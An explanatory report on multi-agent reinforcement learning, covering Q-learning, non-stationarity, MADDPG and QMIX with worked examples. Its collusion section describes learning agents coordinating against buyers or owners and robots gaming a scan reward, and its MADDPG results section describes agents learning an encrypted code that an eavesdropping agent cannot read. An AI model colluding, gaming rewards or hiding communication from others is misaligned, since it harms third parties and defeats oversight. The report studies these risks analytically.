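# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with MADDPG and QMIX, and the risk of collusion among learning agents

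## What changes when several agents learn at once

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores better. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such programs, called agents, in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a unit in a video game or software that sets a shop's prices. Researchers have tried the approach on traffic lights, vehicle fleets, energy use, advertising bids and strategy games such as StarCraft.

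Multi-agent learning is hard because each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do, and the others are still learning. This can make training unstable. Agents that learn to earn money for their separate owners may also end up coordinating in ways that harm others.

### One agent learning alone

At each step an agent sees the state $s$ of its environment, picks an action $a$ and receives a *reward* $r$, a single number. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

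$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, the oldest method that matters here, estimates the values of the best policy. It starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

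$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the current guess is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, so the guess moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. For a single agent that sees the full state, these guesses converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks slowly enough.

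An agent needs to keep trying different actions, which is the problem of *exploration*. It usually does this by taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Designers typically start $\epsilon$ near 1 and lower it during training.

In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, but networks learn poorly from consecutive steps that are nearly identical. Deep Q-learning therefore stores past steps $(s, a, r, s')$ in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. The agent can use each step many times, so it needs less data and learns more stably.

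Actor-critic methods split the work between two learned functions. The *actor* is the policy itself. The *critic* estimates future reward, for instance as a state value $V(s)$, and its only job is to guide the actor's training. After each step the method computes how much better things went than the critic expected, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and changes the actor's parameters $\psi$ accordingly:

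$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$$

An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) derives the many-agent versions of all these methods from the single-agent ones.

### Several agents in one game

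The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". It has a set of states and, for each of $N$ agents, a set of actions. At every step all agents act at the same time, and the list of their actions $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is the *joint action*. The current state and the joint action determine each agent's reward $r_i$ and the probabilities of the next state.

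Rewards can take three forms. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward, $r_1 = \dots = r_N$. In a purely competitive game, such as chess, the rewards sum to zero. All other games are mixed, as when two shops that sell the same goods compete for customers, yet both would earn more if both charged more. The second half of this report is mostly about mixed games.

Agents often see only part of the state. A robot's camera does not show what is behind the wall, and a shop may not know its rival's stock. Each agent then has to act on its own history of observations, and the number of possible policies grows at a startling rate. Take an agent with two actions and two possible observations per step. Over three steps it can meet 7 different histories, which allows $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Over five steps it can meet 31, which allows about two billion, and a pair of such agents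 has more than $10^{18}$ combinations. (This is arithmetic on a formula that Amato gives, and practical methods do not search by enumeration.)

With one agent, "maximise the return" is a complete instruction. With several it is not, as Agents Lab's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out, because the return of one policy depends on everyone else's. Game theory supplies two ideas that repair this. A *best response* is the strategy that earns an agent most against given strategies of the others. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which every agent is already playing a best response:

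$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi'_i} \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid \pi'_i, \pi_{-i}] \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. No agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The agents as a group may still be able to do far better, and so may the people around them.

An early experiment shows how much a policy's results can depend on its opponent. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a two-player soccer game, played on a four-by-five grid, in which Littman trained two Q-learners against each other. One of the policies won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze that policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of about 1,200 games. Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic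 attack has a perfect defence. A second algorithm, which Littman designed to prepare for the worst possible opponent, still won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger. A high score with familiar partners or rivals is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy will do with new ones.

### Why old experience misleads

Two delivery robots, A and B, meet head-on in a corridor with a north lane and a south lane. If they choose different lanes they pass, and each receives +1. If they choose the same lane they collide, and each receives −1. Let $q$ be the probability that B goes north. The value to A of going north is then

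$$Q_A(\text{north}) = (1-q)(+1) + q(-1) = 1 - 2q$$

Early in training, both robots favour the south lane, with $q = 0.2$, and they often collide. North is worth +0.6 to A. B learns from the collisions and shifts to the north lane until $q = 0.9$. North is now worth −0.8 to A, so it has become the wrong action even though neither the corridor nor A's policy has changed.

When several agents learn at once, each faces a *non-stationary* environment, because the other agents keep changing their behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't. The proofs that Q-learning converges assume a stationary environment, so they no longer apply. In some games, the agents' policies may never settle. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, if one player starts to favour paper, the other learns to play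 scissors, and the first then learns to play rock. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this pattern as its basic illustration.

A replay buffer makes this problem worse because records that were accurate when stored can become outdated when another agent changes its behavior. Suppose A has stored 1,000 trials of the north lane, 800 from the early period and 200 from after B moved. The average stored reward is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = +0.32$. A therefore learns that north is a good choice, goes north, and collides nine times out of ten.

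One remedy is to reweight the old records. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) multiplies each record's influence by the probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability of those actions when the step took place. In the corridor, an early record in which B went south gets the weight $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, and one in which B went north gets $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. The weighted average is −0.8, which is correct. But 160 of the 800 early records carry 90% of the early records' total weight, so the estimate depends on relatively few trials. The problem grows with more agents because their ratios are multiplied together.

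Their other, cruder remedy is to add two numbers to each agent's input, the training iteration and the current exploration rate $\epsilon$, so that the network can distinguish early experience from late. They call these numbers a fingerprint.

Foerster and colleagues tested both the fingerprint and reweighting on small StarCraft battles, three marines against three and five against five, with a separate agent controlling each marine. Agents with no replay buffer did poorly throughout. Agents with an ordinary, uncorrected buffer always did better, despite the stale data. For networks without memory, adding the fingerprint improved results much further, while reweighting improved them slightly. For networks with memory, the gains were smaller, and there were none in the three-against-three battles, apparently because such a network can infer from its teammates' random-looking moves that a record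 comes from early in training.

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) therefore go too far when they claim that independent Q-learners cannot use a replay buffer. Old data hurt learning in these battles, but less than having no buffer did. Two scenarios from a single game are weak evidence about other settings. Amato also describes a separate problem, which arises when agents sample at random from their own buffers and so learn from different episodes at the same moment. This problem goes away if all the agents sample the same episode and time step.

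### Who sees what during training

The simplest arrangement is *independent learning*, in which each agent trains on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. It works with any single-agent method and doesn't require agents to share information, which makes it the natural model for rival firms whose pricing programs interact only through the market. However, each agent's environment is non-stationary because the other agents change as they learn, and independent learning does nothing to correct for this. Independent Q-learning has no general guarantee of convergence, though it has often worked well in practice.

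At the opposite extreme, one central controller receives every agent's observations and chooses the whole joint action. It is the only learner, so there is no non-stationarity from other learners. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with 10 actions each have $10^5 = 100{,}000$ joint actions, and a sixth agent makes it a million. The controller also needs fast, reliable communication with every agent for as long as the system runs, and this arrangement makes sense only when the agents share a goal.

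The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents when each new agent adds actions of its own. Agents Lab gives the counterexample of a power plant with 1,000 control settings, each with $k$ possible values, which has $k^{1000}$ joint actions whether one agent sets them all or fifty agents share them. Dividing the settings among more agents only reduces the number of actions each agent chooses from.

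*Centralised training with decentralised execution*, which Amato describes as the most common choice, sits between these extremes. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Using every agent's actions helps in the corridor because the value of "A north, B north" stays at −1, while the value of "north" to A changes from +0.6 to −0.8 as B learns. Lowe and colleagues point out that once the learner knows every agent's actions, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on any agent's policy. Their method, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input, while QMIX trains a team through one combined value built from the agents' separate values.

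Some difficulties remain even with central information. The corridor has two equally good solutions, A north with B south and the reverse, and a robot that knows the value of all four joint actions still has to guess which solution its partner will choose. In longer problems, the rewards that follow a joint action also depend on what the other agents do next, so the values a central critic is trying to estimate change as those agents learn.

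### When coordination becomes collusion

Designers usually want their agents to coordinate. For example, two delivery robots that meet at a narrow doorway could plausibly learn to take turns going first. They would then stop blocking each other, and their owner would get more deliveries.

Suppose two bidding programs follow the same rule at a daily auction for an item worth 10 to each of them. If they compete, the price rises to about 10 and the seller gets nearly all the value. If they take turns winning at a price of 1, each bidder gains an average of 4.5 per auction and the seller receives 1. An engineer who looked only at the two policies could not tell the auction from the doorway, because the difference is in who loses out.

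*Collusion* in this report means coordination that benefits the agents at the expense of others, such as buyers or the system's owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) acknowledges that there is no universal definition. The usual definitions also require the cooperation to be secretive, but secrecy and intent are hard to detect in a table of Q-values. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues offer a general formal account for learning agents in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the weaker version of that account, which judges collusion by the payoffs the parties actually receive, regardless of intent. The stronger version also requires the agents' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium.

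Any test on payoffs needs a baseline, and *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the Nash equilibrium. Colluding agents earn more than they would at that equilibrium, and a third party ends up worse off. The paper's formal definition also requires that the agents' strategies include punishment for any agent that deviates, as in the trigger strategies discussed later. Without this condition, a test could count two pricing programs as colluding when they have simply failed to learn how to compete, because that failure also leaves buyers worse off. Where the cause of a high price is in dispute, the neutral term is *supracompetitive price*, meaning a price above the Nash level for whatever reason.

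Most examples of collusion involve rivals who learn to cooperate, but agents with a shared reward can also collude. For example, a team of warehouse robots rewarded for every parcel scan could learn to pass the same parcel back and forth under the scanner. The robots have no conflicting interests and work together well, but their cooperation harms the owner, who wanted the parcels shipped.

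## Training with a central critic for each agent: MADDPG

MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, gives every agent two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor picks the agent's action from its own observation. The critic estimates that agent's return from the observations and actions of all the agents. After training, the agents use only their actors. Lowe and colleagues designed the method for agents that share a reward, compete, or do some of each. Newer methods have largely replaced MADDPG, according to Amato, but many of them still use its central critics.

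### The single-agent method underneath

MADDPG extends DDPG. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG for problems in which an action is a quantity, such as the torque on a motor. Q-learning has to find the action with the highest value at every step, which is easy with four actions but slow with infinitely many. Dividing the range into a few settings doesn't help much, because a robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ actions.

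DDPG's actor $\mu(s)$ outputs one definite action instead of a probability for each. The critic $Q(s,a)$ is a smooth function of the action, so the method can compute whether a slightly larger or smaller action would have a higher value. It then changes the actor's parameters $\theta$ in that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, \mu(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\right]$$

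$J$ is the expected return. The first factor is the effect of the parameters on the action, and the second is the slope of the value with respect to the action.

A deterministic actor never tries anything new, so DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training. It also keeps a second, slow copy of each network, called a target network. Without these copies the critic would train towards targets that it computes itself, and its errors could feed on themselves. After each update the copy's parameters $\theta'$ move a small step towards the originals:

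$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$$

At $\tau = 0.01$, a copy closes about 63% of the gap to a fixed original in 100 updates. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned very poorly in many tasks without target networks. With them, it solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, but in a driving game, some training runs produced a policy that could complete the circuit while others produced no sensible policy.

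### One round of training

MADDPG repeats the following steps. Here $x$ is the information the critics receive, which in the simplest case consists of all agents' observations $(o_1, \dots, o_N)$.

1. Each agent picks $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$ plus noise, and all agents act at once.
2. The algorithm stores the joint experience $(x, a_1, \dots, a_N, r_1, \dots, r_N, x')$ in a replay buffer.
3. For agent $i$, it draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each record, using the target networks $Q'_i$ and $\mu'_k$:

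$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N), \qquad a'_k = \mu'_k(o'_k)$$

4. It fits agent $i$'s critic by reducing the average of $(Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y)^2$.
5. It moves agent $i$'s actor along the slope of that critic:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

6. Once it has done this for every agent, it moves all target networks a small step.

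The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper has a slip in its target, which feeds the *current* observations to the target actors although it needs their actions for the next step. *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) gives the target with the next observations, as above.

Lowe and colleagues used small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and a buffer of a million records. They updated the networks after every 100 new records, in batches of 1,024, with a learning rate of 0.01, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. These are reasonable starting values for similar small simulations, but there's no reason to expect them to suit most other problems.

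Each critic trains only on its own agent's reward $r_i$, so MADDPG can handle agents with conflicting interests. In a zero-sum game, one critic can estimate that a joint action is worth +5 to its agent while the other estimates −5 for its own. A single shared critic would give both agents the same value. When a team shares one reward, the separate critics all estimate the same value, and Amato's version for teams uses just one critic.

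The critics take every agent's action as input because this makes their environment stationary. Formally, for any two sets of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$P(s'|s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s'|s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s'|s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

Old records therefore remain usable, although the critic's estimates must still follow the agents' changing behaviour in later steps. Step 3 helps by taking the next actions from the target actors, which closely follow the current policies, instead of reusing the actions the agents took when the record was made.

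The equation also assumes that the critic receives the full state $s$. If $x$ omits part of the state, the other agents' policies can affect how likely each value of the missing part is, and some of the non-stationarity returns.

### An update by hand

Take two agents that each choose a number and do best when the numbers add up to 1. Suppose agent 1's critic has already learned the exact value:

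$$Q_1 = -(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial a_1} = -2(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

Suppose agent 1's actor outputs $a_1 = 0.2$. If the record in the batch has $a_2 = 0.4$, the slope is $-2 \times (-0.4) = +0.8$, so agent 1 should raise its number. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.28, and the value improves from −0.16 to about −0.10. If the record has $a_2 = 1.1$, the sum is too large, so the slope is −0.6 and agent 1 should lower its number.

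The direction of the update therefore depends on $a_2$, and in step 5 MADDPG takes $a_2$ from the replay buffer. Imagine that agent 2 used to play 1.1 and has since switched to 0.4, but that 60% of the records are still old. The average slope is

$$0.6 \times (-0.6) + 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.04$$

Agent 1 slightly lowers its number, although raising it would work better with its partner's current policy. The critic's values are correct for every joint action in this example. The error comes from using stale data in the actor's update, which the stationarity argument does not cover.

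Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, identify this as a weakness of MADDPG and show it in a small game. Two agents each choose a number, and the reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Everywhere else, they receive a penalty that grows with the distance from the origin. If only one agent moves away from the origin, the pair leaves the path and is penalised, so staying put looks best unless the partner moves too. This is *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents settle on a safe, inferior action because the best one is penalised when a partner explores. MADDPG got stuck within 200,000 steps. A variant that took all agents' actions from their current policies and updated those policies jointly found the optimum.

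Peng and colleagues credit both changes. But for a smooth critic and actors with separate parameters, the joint gradient is the individual gradients concatenated, so using current actions probably accounts for most of the improvement. That change is also easy to add to an existing implementation.

Exploration has a similar effect. The stored actions include exploration noise, so agents partly adapt to random moves that their partners will not make later. The convergence analysis in *3DPG* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and suggests that MADDPG users stop exploring after some time and lower the learning rates as training goes on.

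### Does a central critic make learning less noisy?

Lowe and colleagues had a second argument for central critics. When an agent's reward depends on what many other agents do, the agent can learn little from a single trial about whether its own action was good. They illustrate this with $N$ agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and learn from raw rewards without a critic. They prove that the chance that a gradient estimate points in a useful direction then falls as $0.5^N$.

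The main text and the proof use different rewards. In the main text, the agents receive 1 if all their actions are the same. "All zeros" and "all ones" then earn the same reward, so when each agent chooses 1 with probability one half, no agent gains by favouring either action. The true gradient is therefore zero, and no estimate can point in its direction. The proof in the appendix instead gives a reward of 1 only if all agents choose 1. (It also drops a factor of 2 from the gradient, which doesn't affect the result.) With that reward, the estimate is zero and the agents learn nothing from a trial unless they all happen to choose 1. The chance of that is 25% for two agents, about 3% for five and about 0.1% for ten.

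So the result holds for the reward in the appendix and is mainly about rare rewards. The variance of the gradient falls as $N$ grows, as Lowe and colleagues note, but the average gradient falls faster.

A central critic would not help in this game. Because the game lasts one step, a perfect central critic returns exactly the reward that the agents received, so the estimate is non-zero just as rarely as before. A perfect local critic, which takes only the agent's own action as input, would do better. It averages over the other agents' actions and gives the agent a small push towards 1 every time the agent plays 1. But the local critic needs many trials to learn such a small average.

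*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version. Once central and local critics have converged, they give the actors the same gradient on average, but the central critic's gradient is at least as noisy. In one example, two agents make breakfast together. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks a drink at random, a central critic values cereal at 3 in half the trials and at 0 in the rest, while a local critic always values it at 1.5.

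Their proof covers actors that choose their actions at random. MADDPG's actors are deterministic, but the same thing happens in the adding game. If $a_2$ is 0.4 in half the records and 1.1 in the other half, MADDPG's slope for agent 1 switches between +0.8 and −0.6. A local critic would give the average, +0.1, each time.

The proof assumes that critics have fully converged, which real critics never do. Before convergence, a critic that knows all the actions has steadier targets to learn from, so central critics tend to be less biased than local ones, though noisier. In most of Lyu and colleagues' tests, including a predator-prey task from the 2017 paper, the two performed about equally, and in a few the central critic was less stable. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later and fuller analysis, also found neither type clearly better across tasks. Lowe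 and colleagues' explanation of why their method works is therefore at best incomplete.

### What the agents learned in 2017

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world where agents move, push each other and sometimes send messages. They mainly compared it with DDPG agents, each trained independently with a critic that received only that agent's own observation and action.

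The clearest result comes from a task with a speaker and a listener. The listener has to reach one of three coloured landmarks, but only the speaker, which can't move, observes which one is the target. After 25,000 episodes of training, the MADDPG listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for DDPG and between 13.6% and 24.8% for four other single-agent methods. Listeners trained by the single-agent methods learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

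Lowe and colleagues suspect that the independent agents lacked a consistent signal. If the speaker names the right colour and the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker gets a bad reward for a correct message. The independent agents could solve the task when the listener only had to reconstruct the message in a single step, so the difficulty grew with the length of the episode.

In the physical deception task, a team tries to reach a target landmark while an adversary, who doesn't know which landmark is the target, tries to reach it too. The team's best plan is to spread out over all the landmarks. With two agents and two landmarks, Lowe and colleagues report that MADDPG teams covered both landmarks about 94% of the time. In their results table, however, this figure is a weaker measure, the share of episodes in which the team got close to the target. The adversary got close in 39.2% of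 episodes when trained with MADDPG and 16.4% when trained with DDPG. With four agents, MADDPG teams succeeded in 81.5% of episodes against a MADDPG adversary, compared with 35.7% for DDPG teams.

The gains were smaller when the agents only needed to move well. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase faster prey. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. In cooperative navigation, where agents must spread out over landmarks without colliding, three MADDPG agents had 0.209 collisions per episode, compared with 0.375 for DDPG. With six agents, MADDPG had 1.366 and DDPG had 1.585, and the two methods kept almost exactly the same distance from the landmarks.

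The covert communication task is the most relevant to the later question of collusion. Alice sends Bob one of two possible messages, so a random guess is right half the time. A third agent, Eve, listens in. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve doesn't have, and they lose reward when Eve reconstructs the message, so they have a reason to encrypt it.

| Method for Eve | Method for Alice and Bob | Eve correct | Bob correct | Gap (points) |
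|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 52.1% | 96.5% | 44.4 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 44.4% | 96.8% | 52.4 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 67.6% | 92.7% | 25.1 |

Lowe and colleagues highlight the gaps between Bob's and Eve's success when DDPG trained Eve, 52.4% against 25.1%. The first row is a harder test because Eve also had a central critic. Alice and Bob, trained with MADDPG, still kept her close to guessing, which DDPG pairs never did.

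So two learning agents can develop a private code that a third learning agent fails to break. But the designers encouraged this by penalising Alice and Bob for every message that Eve read, so the experiment is not evidence that agents would hide their messages without that penalty.

MADDPG's designers ran all these comparisons themselves, using ten training runs for the communication and deception tasks and only three for the others. Their tables give averages without error ranges. The gap in the speaker-listener task is large enough to be convincing anyway, but the differences in the six-agent navigation task may be too small.

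### Unknown policies and unfamiliar opponents

The target in step 3 requires every agent's current policy, which is available in a simulator that one team controls. When the other policies aren't available, agent $i$ can learn a model of each other agent $j$ by maximizing the model's probability of $j$'s observed actions, plus a small bonus that keeps the model from becoming too certain. The target then uses the modelled actions instead of the true ones.

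In the speaker-listener task, agents with models of the other agents' policies succeeded as often as agents with the true policies, and training took about as long. This held even though the speaker's model of the listener remained quite far from the listener's real policy. But the method still uses the other agents' observations and actions as training data, which rival firms would not normally share.

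A harder problem is that agents fit their behaviour to the partners and opponents they train with. In the adding game, an agent whose partner always plays 0.4 learns to play 0.6. If a partner from another training run plays 1.1, the agent still plays 0.6 and scores −0.49, although playing −0.1 would have given a perfect result. The critic can't correct this because it isn't used after training.

Lowe and colleagues' remedy is to train an ensemble of $K$ policies for each agent and pick one at random at the start of each episode, so that the other agents can't specialise against a single policy. Each policy has its own replay buffer. With two or three policies per agent, the benefits were uneven. In physical deception, an adversary with an ensemble occupied the target for 5.55 frames per episode against a team with single policies, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. In keep-away,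 where the adversary tries to block a team from its target, the improvement was only from 7.94 to 8.35. Training also requires more experience, because each extra policy needs its own.

Another remedy is to train each agent as if all the others act against it. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) describes a variant called M3DDPG that does this. Finding the others' worst possible actions is usually intractable, so M3DDPG shifts their actions one small step in the direction that lowers the agent's value. In the adding game, a step of size 0.1 moves $a_2$ from 0.4 to 0.32 and raises the slope for agent 1 from 0.8 to 0.96, so agent 1 prepares for a partner who contributes a little less than expected.

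One small step explores only behaviour close to what the other agents do now. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that an agent trained this way can still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. An ensemble can have the same problem if all its members have learned similar behaviour.

### Size, discrete actions and memory

The number of critics grows with the number of agents, and so does the input to each critic. If each agent's observation and action together take 25 numbers, three agents need three critics with 75 inputs each, and fifty agents need fifty critics with 1,250 inputs each. Lowe and colleagues suggest that a critic could take input only from nearby agents, but they didn't test this. Peng and colleagues also argue that a single large critic over all agents becomes hard to learn as the team grows.

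MADDPG also needs a workaround for discrete actions, because a choice between "left" and "right" can't be differentiated. The usual one is the Gumbel-Softmax estimator. The actor gives each action a score, adds random noise to each score, and takes the action with the highest total. The algorithm then computes the gradient as if the agent had taken a smooth blend of all the actions. A setting called the temperature controls how even the blend is. With scores of 2 and 1 and no noise, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1 and 0. High temperatures bias the gradient, since the blend differs from what the agent did, and low temperatures make it erratic.

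This choice can matter a good deal. Tilbury and colleagues infer from the original code that MADDPG used a temperature of 1. They compared this setting with four alternatives on nine cooperative grid-world tasks. The best alternative, a newer estimator with less noise, raised returns by up to 55% and learned faster. A poor result for MADDPG in a discrete environment may therefore be due more to the estimator than to the central critic.

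The original actors also choose actions using only the latest observation. Amato recommends giving them the history of observations instead, and warns against critics that are given the true state but not that history. His example is a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for it before opening one. A critic that is always given the tiger's location cannot represent the benefit of listening, so the actors learn to open a door without listening first. Critics that take both the state and the agents' histories avoid this bias. According to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they often perform well even though their gradients are the noisiest in theory.

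## Training a team through one combined value: QMIX

QMIX trains a team of agents that share one reward and choose from a list of separate actions, such as "left", "right" and "attack". Each agent $i$ learns an action value $Q_i$ from its own history of observations and actions, $h_i$, and picks the action with the highest value, so QMIX has no actors. During training, another network combines the values of the chosen actions into one number, $Q_{tot}$, which estimates the team's return. After training, the agents keep only their own networks. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced the method in *QMIX* (2018) and gave its fullest account in a journal paper, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

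### When separate choices make the best joint choice

A combined value is useful only if the agents can still act on it separately. If each agent picks its own best action, the result should be the joint action with the highest combined value:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\right)$$

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM) in *QTRAN*. It also reduces the computation needed for training. Q-learning needs the highest value in the next state. For five agents with 10 actions each, the algorithm can find it by looking up 50 individual values and combining each agent's highest, instead of comparing 100,000 joint actions.

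The simplest way to satisfy IGM is to add the values up. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n)$$

If agent 1's two actions have values 2 and 5, and agent 2's have values 1 and 3, the largest sum is $5 + 3 = 8$, and the agents reach it when each picks its own highest-valued action. But the separate values are not estimates of any agent's return. Adding 10 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 10 from all of agent 2's leaves every sum unchanged, so the values don't reliably show how much each agent contributed.

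QMIX relaxes the sum. $Q_{tot}$ may be any function of the agents' values that never falls when one of them rises:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Such a function is *monotonic*. The subscript $s$ means that the function can differ from state to state.

The proof that monotonicity is enough takes only a few lines. Start with any joint action $(a_1, a_2)$ of two agents, and let $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$ be the actions that each agent values most. Replace $a_1$ with $a_1^*$. Agent 1's value rises or stays the same, agent 2's hasn't changed, and so $Q_{tot}$ can't fall. Then replace $a_2$ with $a_2^*$, and again $Q_{tot}$ can't fall:

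$$f_s(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2)) \le f_s(Q_1(a_1^*), Q_2(a_2)) \le f_s(Q_1(a_1^*), Q_2(a_2^*))$$

The starting point was arbitrary, so no joint action beats $(a_1^*, a_2^*)$. With more agents, the argument needs one replacement for each.

A monotonic function can have flat stretches where a rise in $Q_i$ changes nothing, so several joint actions may tie for best. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states more carefully that the agents' own best actions together always form one of the best joint actions.

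### The networks and the loss

QMIX uses three kinds of network.

Each agent has an *agent network*, which takes the agent's latest observation and previous action and outputs a value for each available action. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries forward a summary of earlier steps, so its outputs can depend on the whole history. In the StarCraft experiments, all agents shared one set of weights, and each agent's input included its identity number so that agents could still behave differently.

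The *mixing network* takes the value of each agent's chosen action and outputs $Q_{tot}$. All its weights are zero or positive, and its activation function never decreases, so raising any input never lowers the output. The biases (constant terms) can have either sign because they can't make the slope negative.

*Hypernetworks* take the global state as input and output the mixing network's weights and biases. QMIX uses the absolute value of each weight so that none is negative. For example, a weight of −0.5 becomes 0.5.

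The state could instead go straight into the mixing network as an extra input, but then $Q_{tot}$ would have to be monotonic in the state as well. Such a network couldn't represent team prospects that are good when an enemy is very close or very far away but bad in between. Hypernetworks let the state affect $Q_{tot}$ non-monotonically.

Amato explains that the true state can bias a critic but doesn't bias QMIX, because QMIX uses the state only to supplement the histories, and the agents still choose actions from $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$.

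Rashid and colleagues use ELU as the mixing network's activation function instead of the more common ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Because the network's weights are never negative, negative agent values tend to stay negative inside it. ReLU would erase them, leaving the agents no gradient to learn from. ELU avoids this because it keeps a slope for negative inputs.

Training works as in deep Q-learning, with $Q_{tot}$ in place of a single agent's value. For each stored step, the algorithm uses target networks to compute $y$ and then reduces the squared error $L$:

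$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q'_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}', s'), \qquad L = \left(y - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}, s)\right)^2$$

The error is propagated back through the mixing network into every agent network. If $Q_{tot}$ was 3 too low and currently depends four times as strongly on agent 1's value as on agent 2's, the upward training signal for agent 1's value is four times as large as the one for agent 2's.

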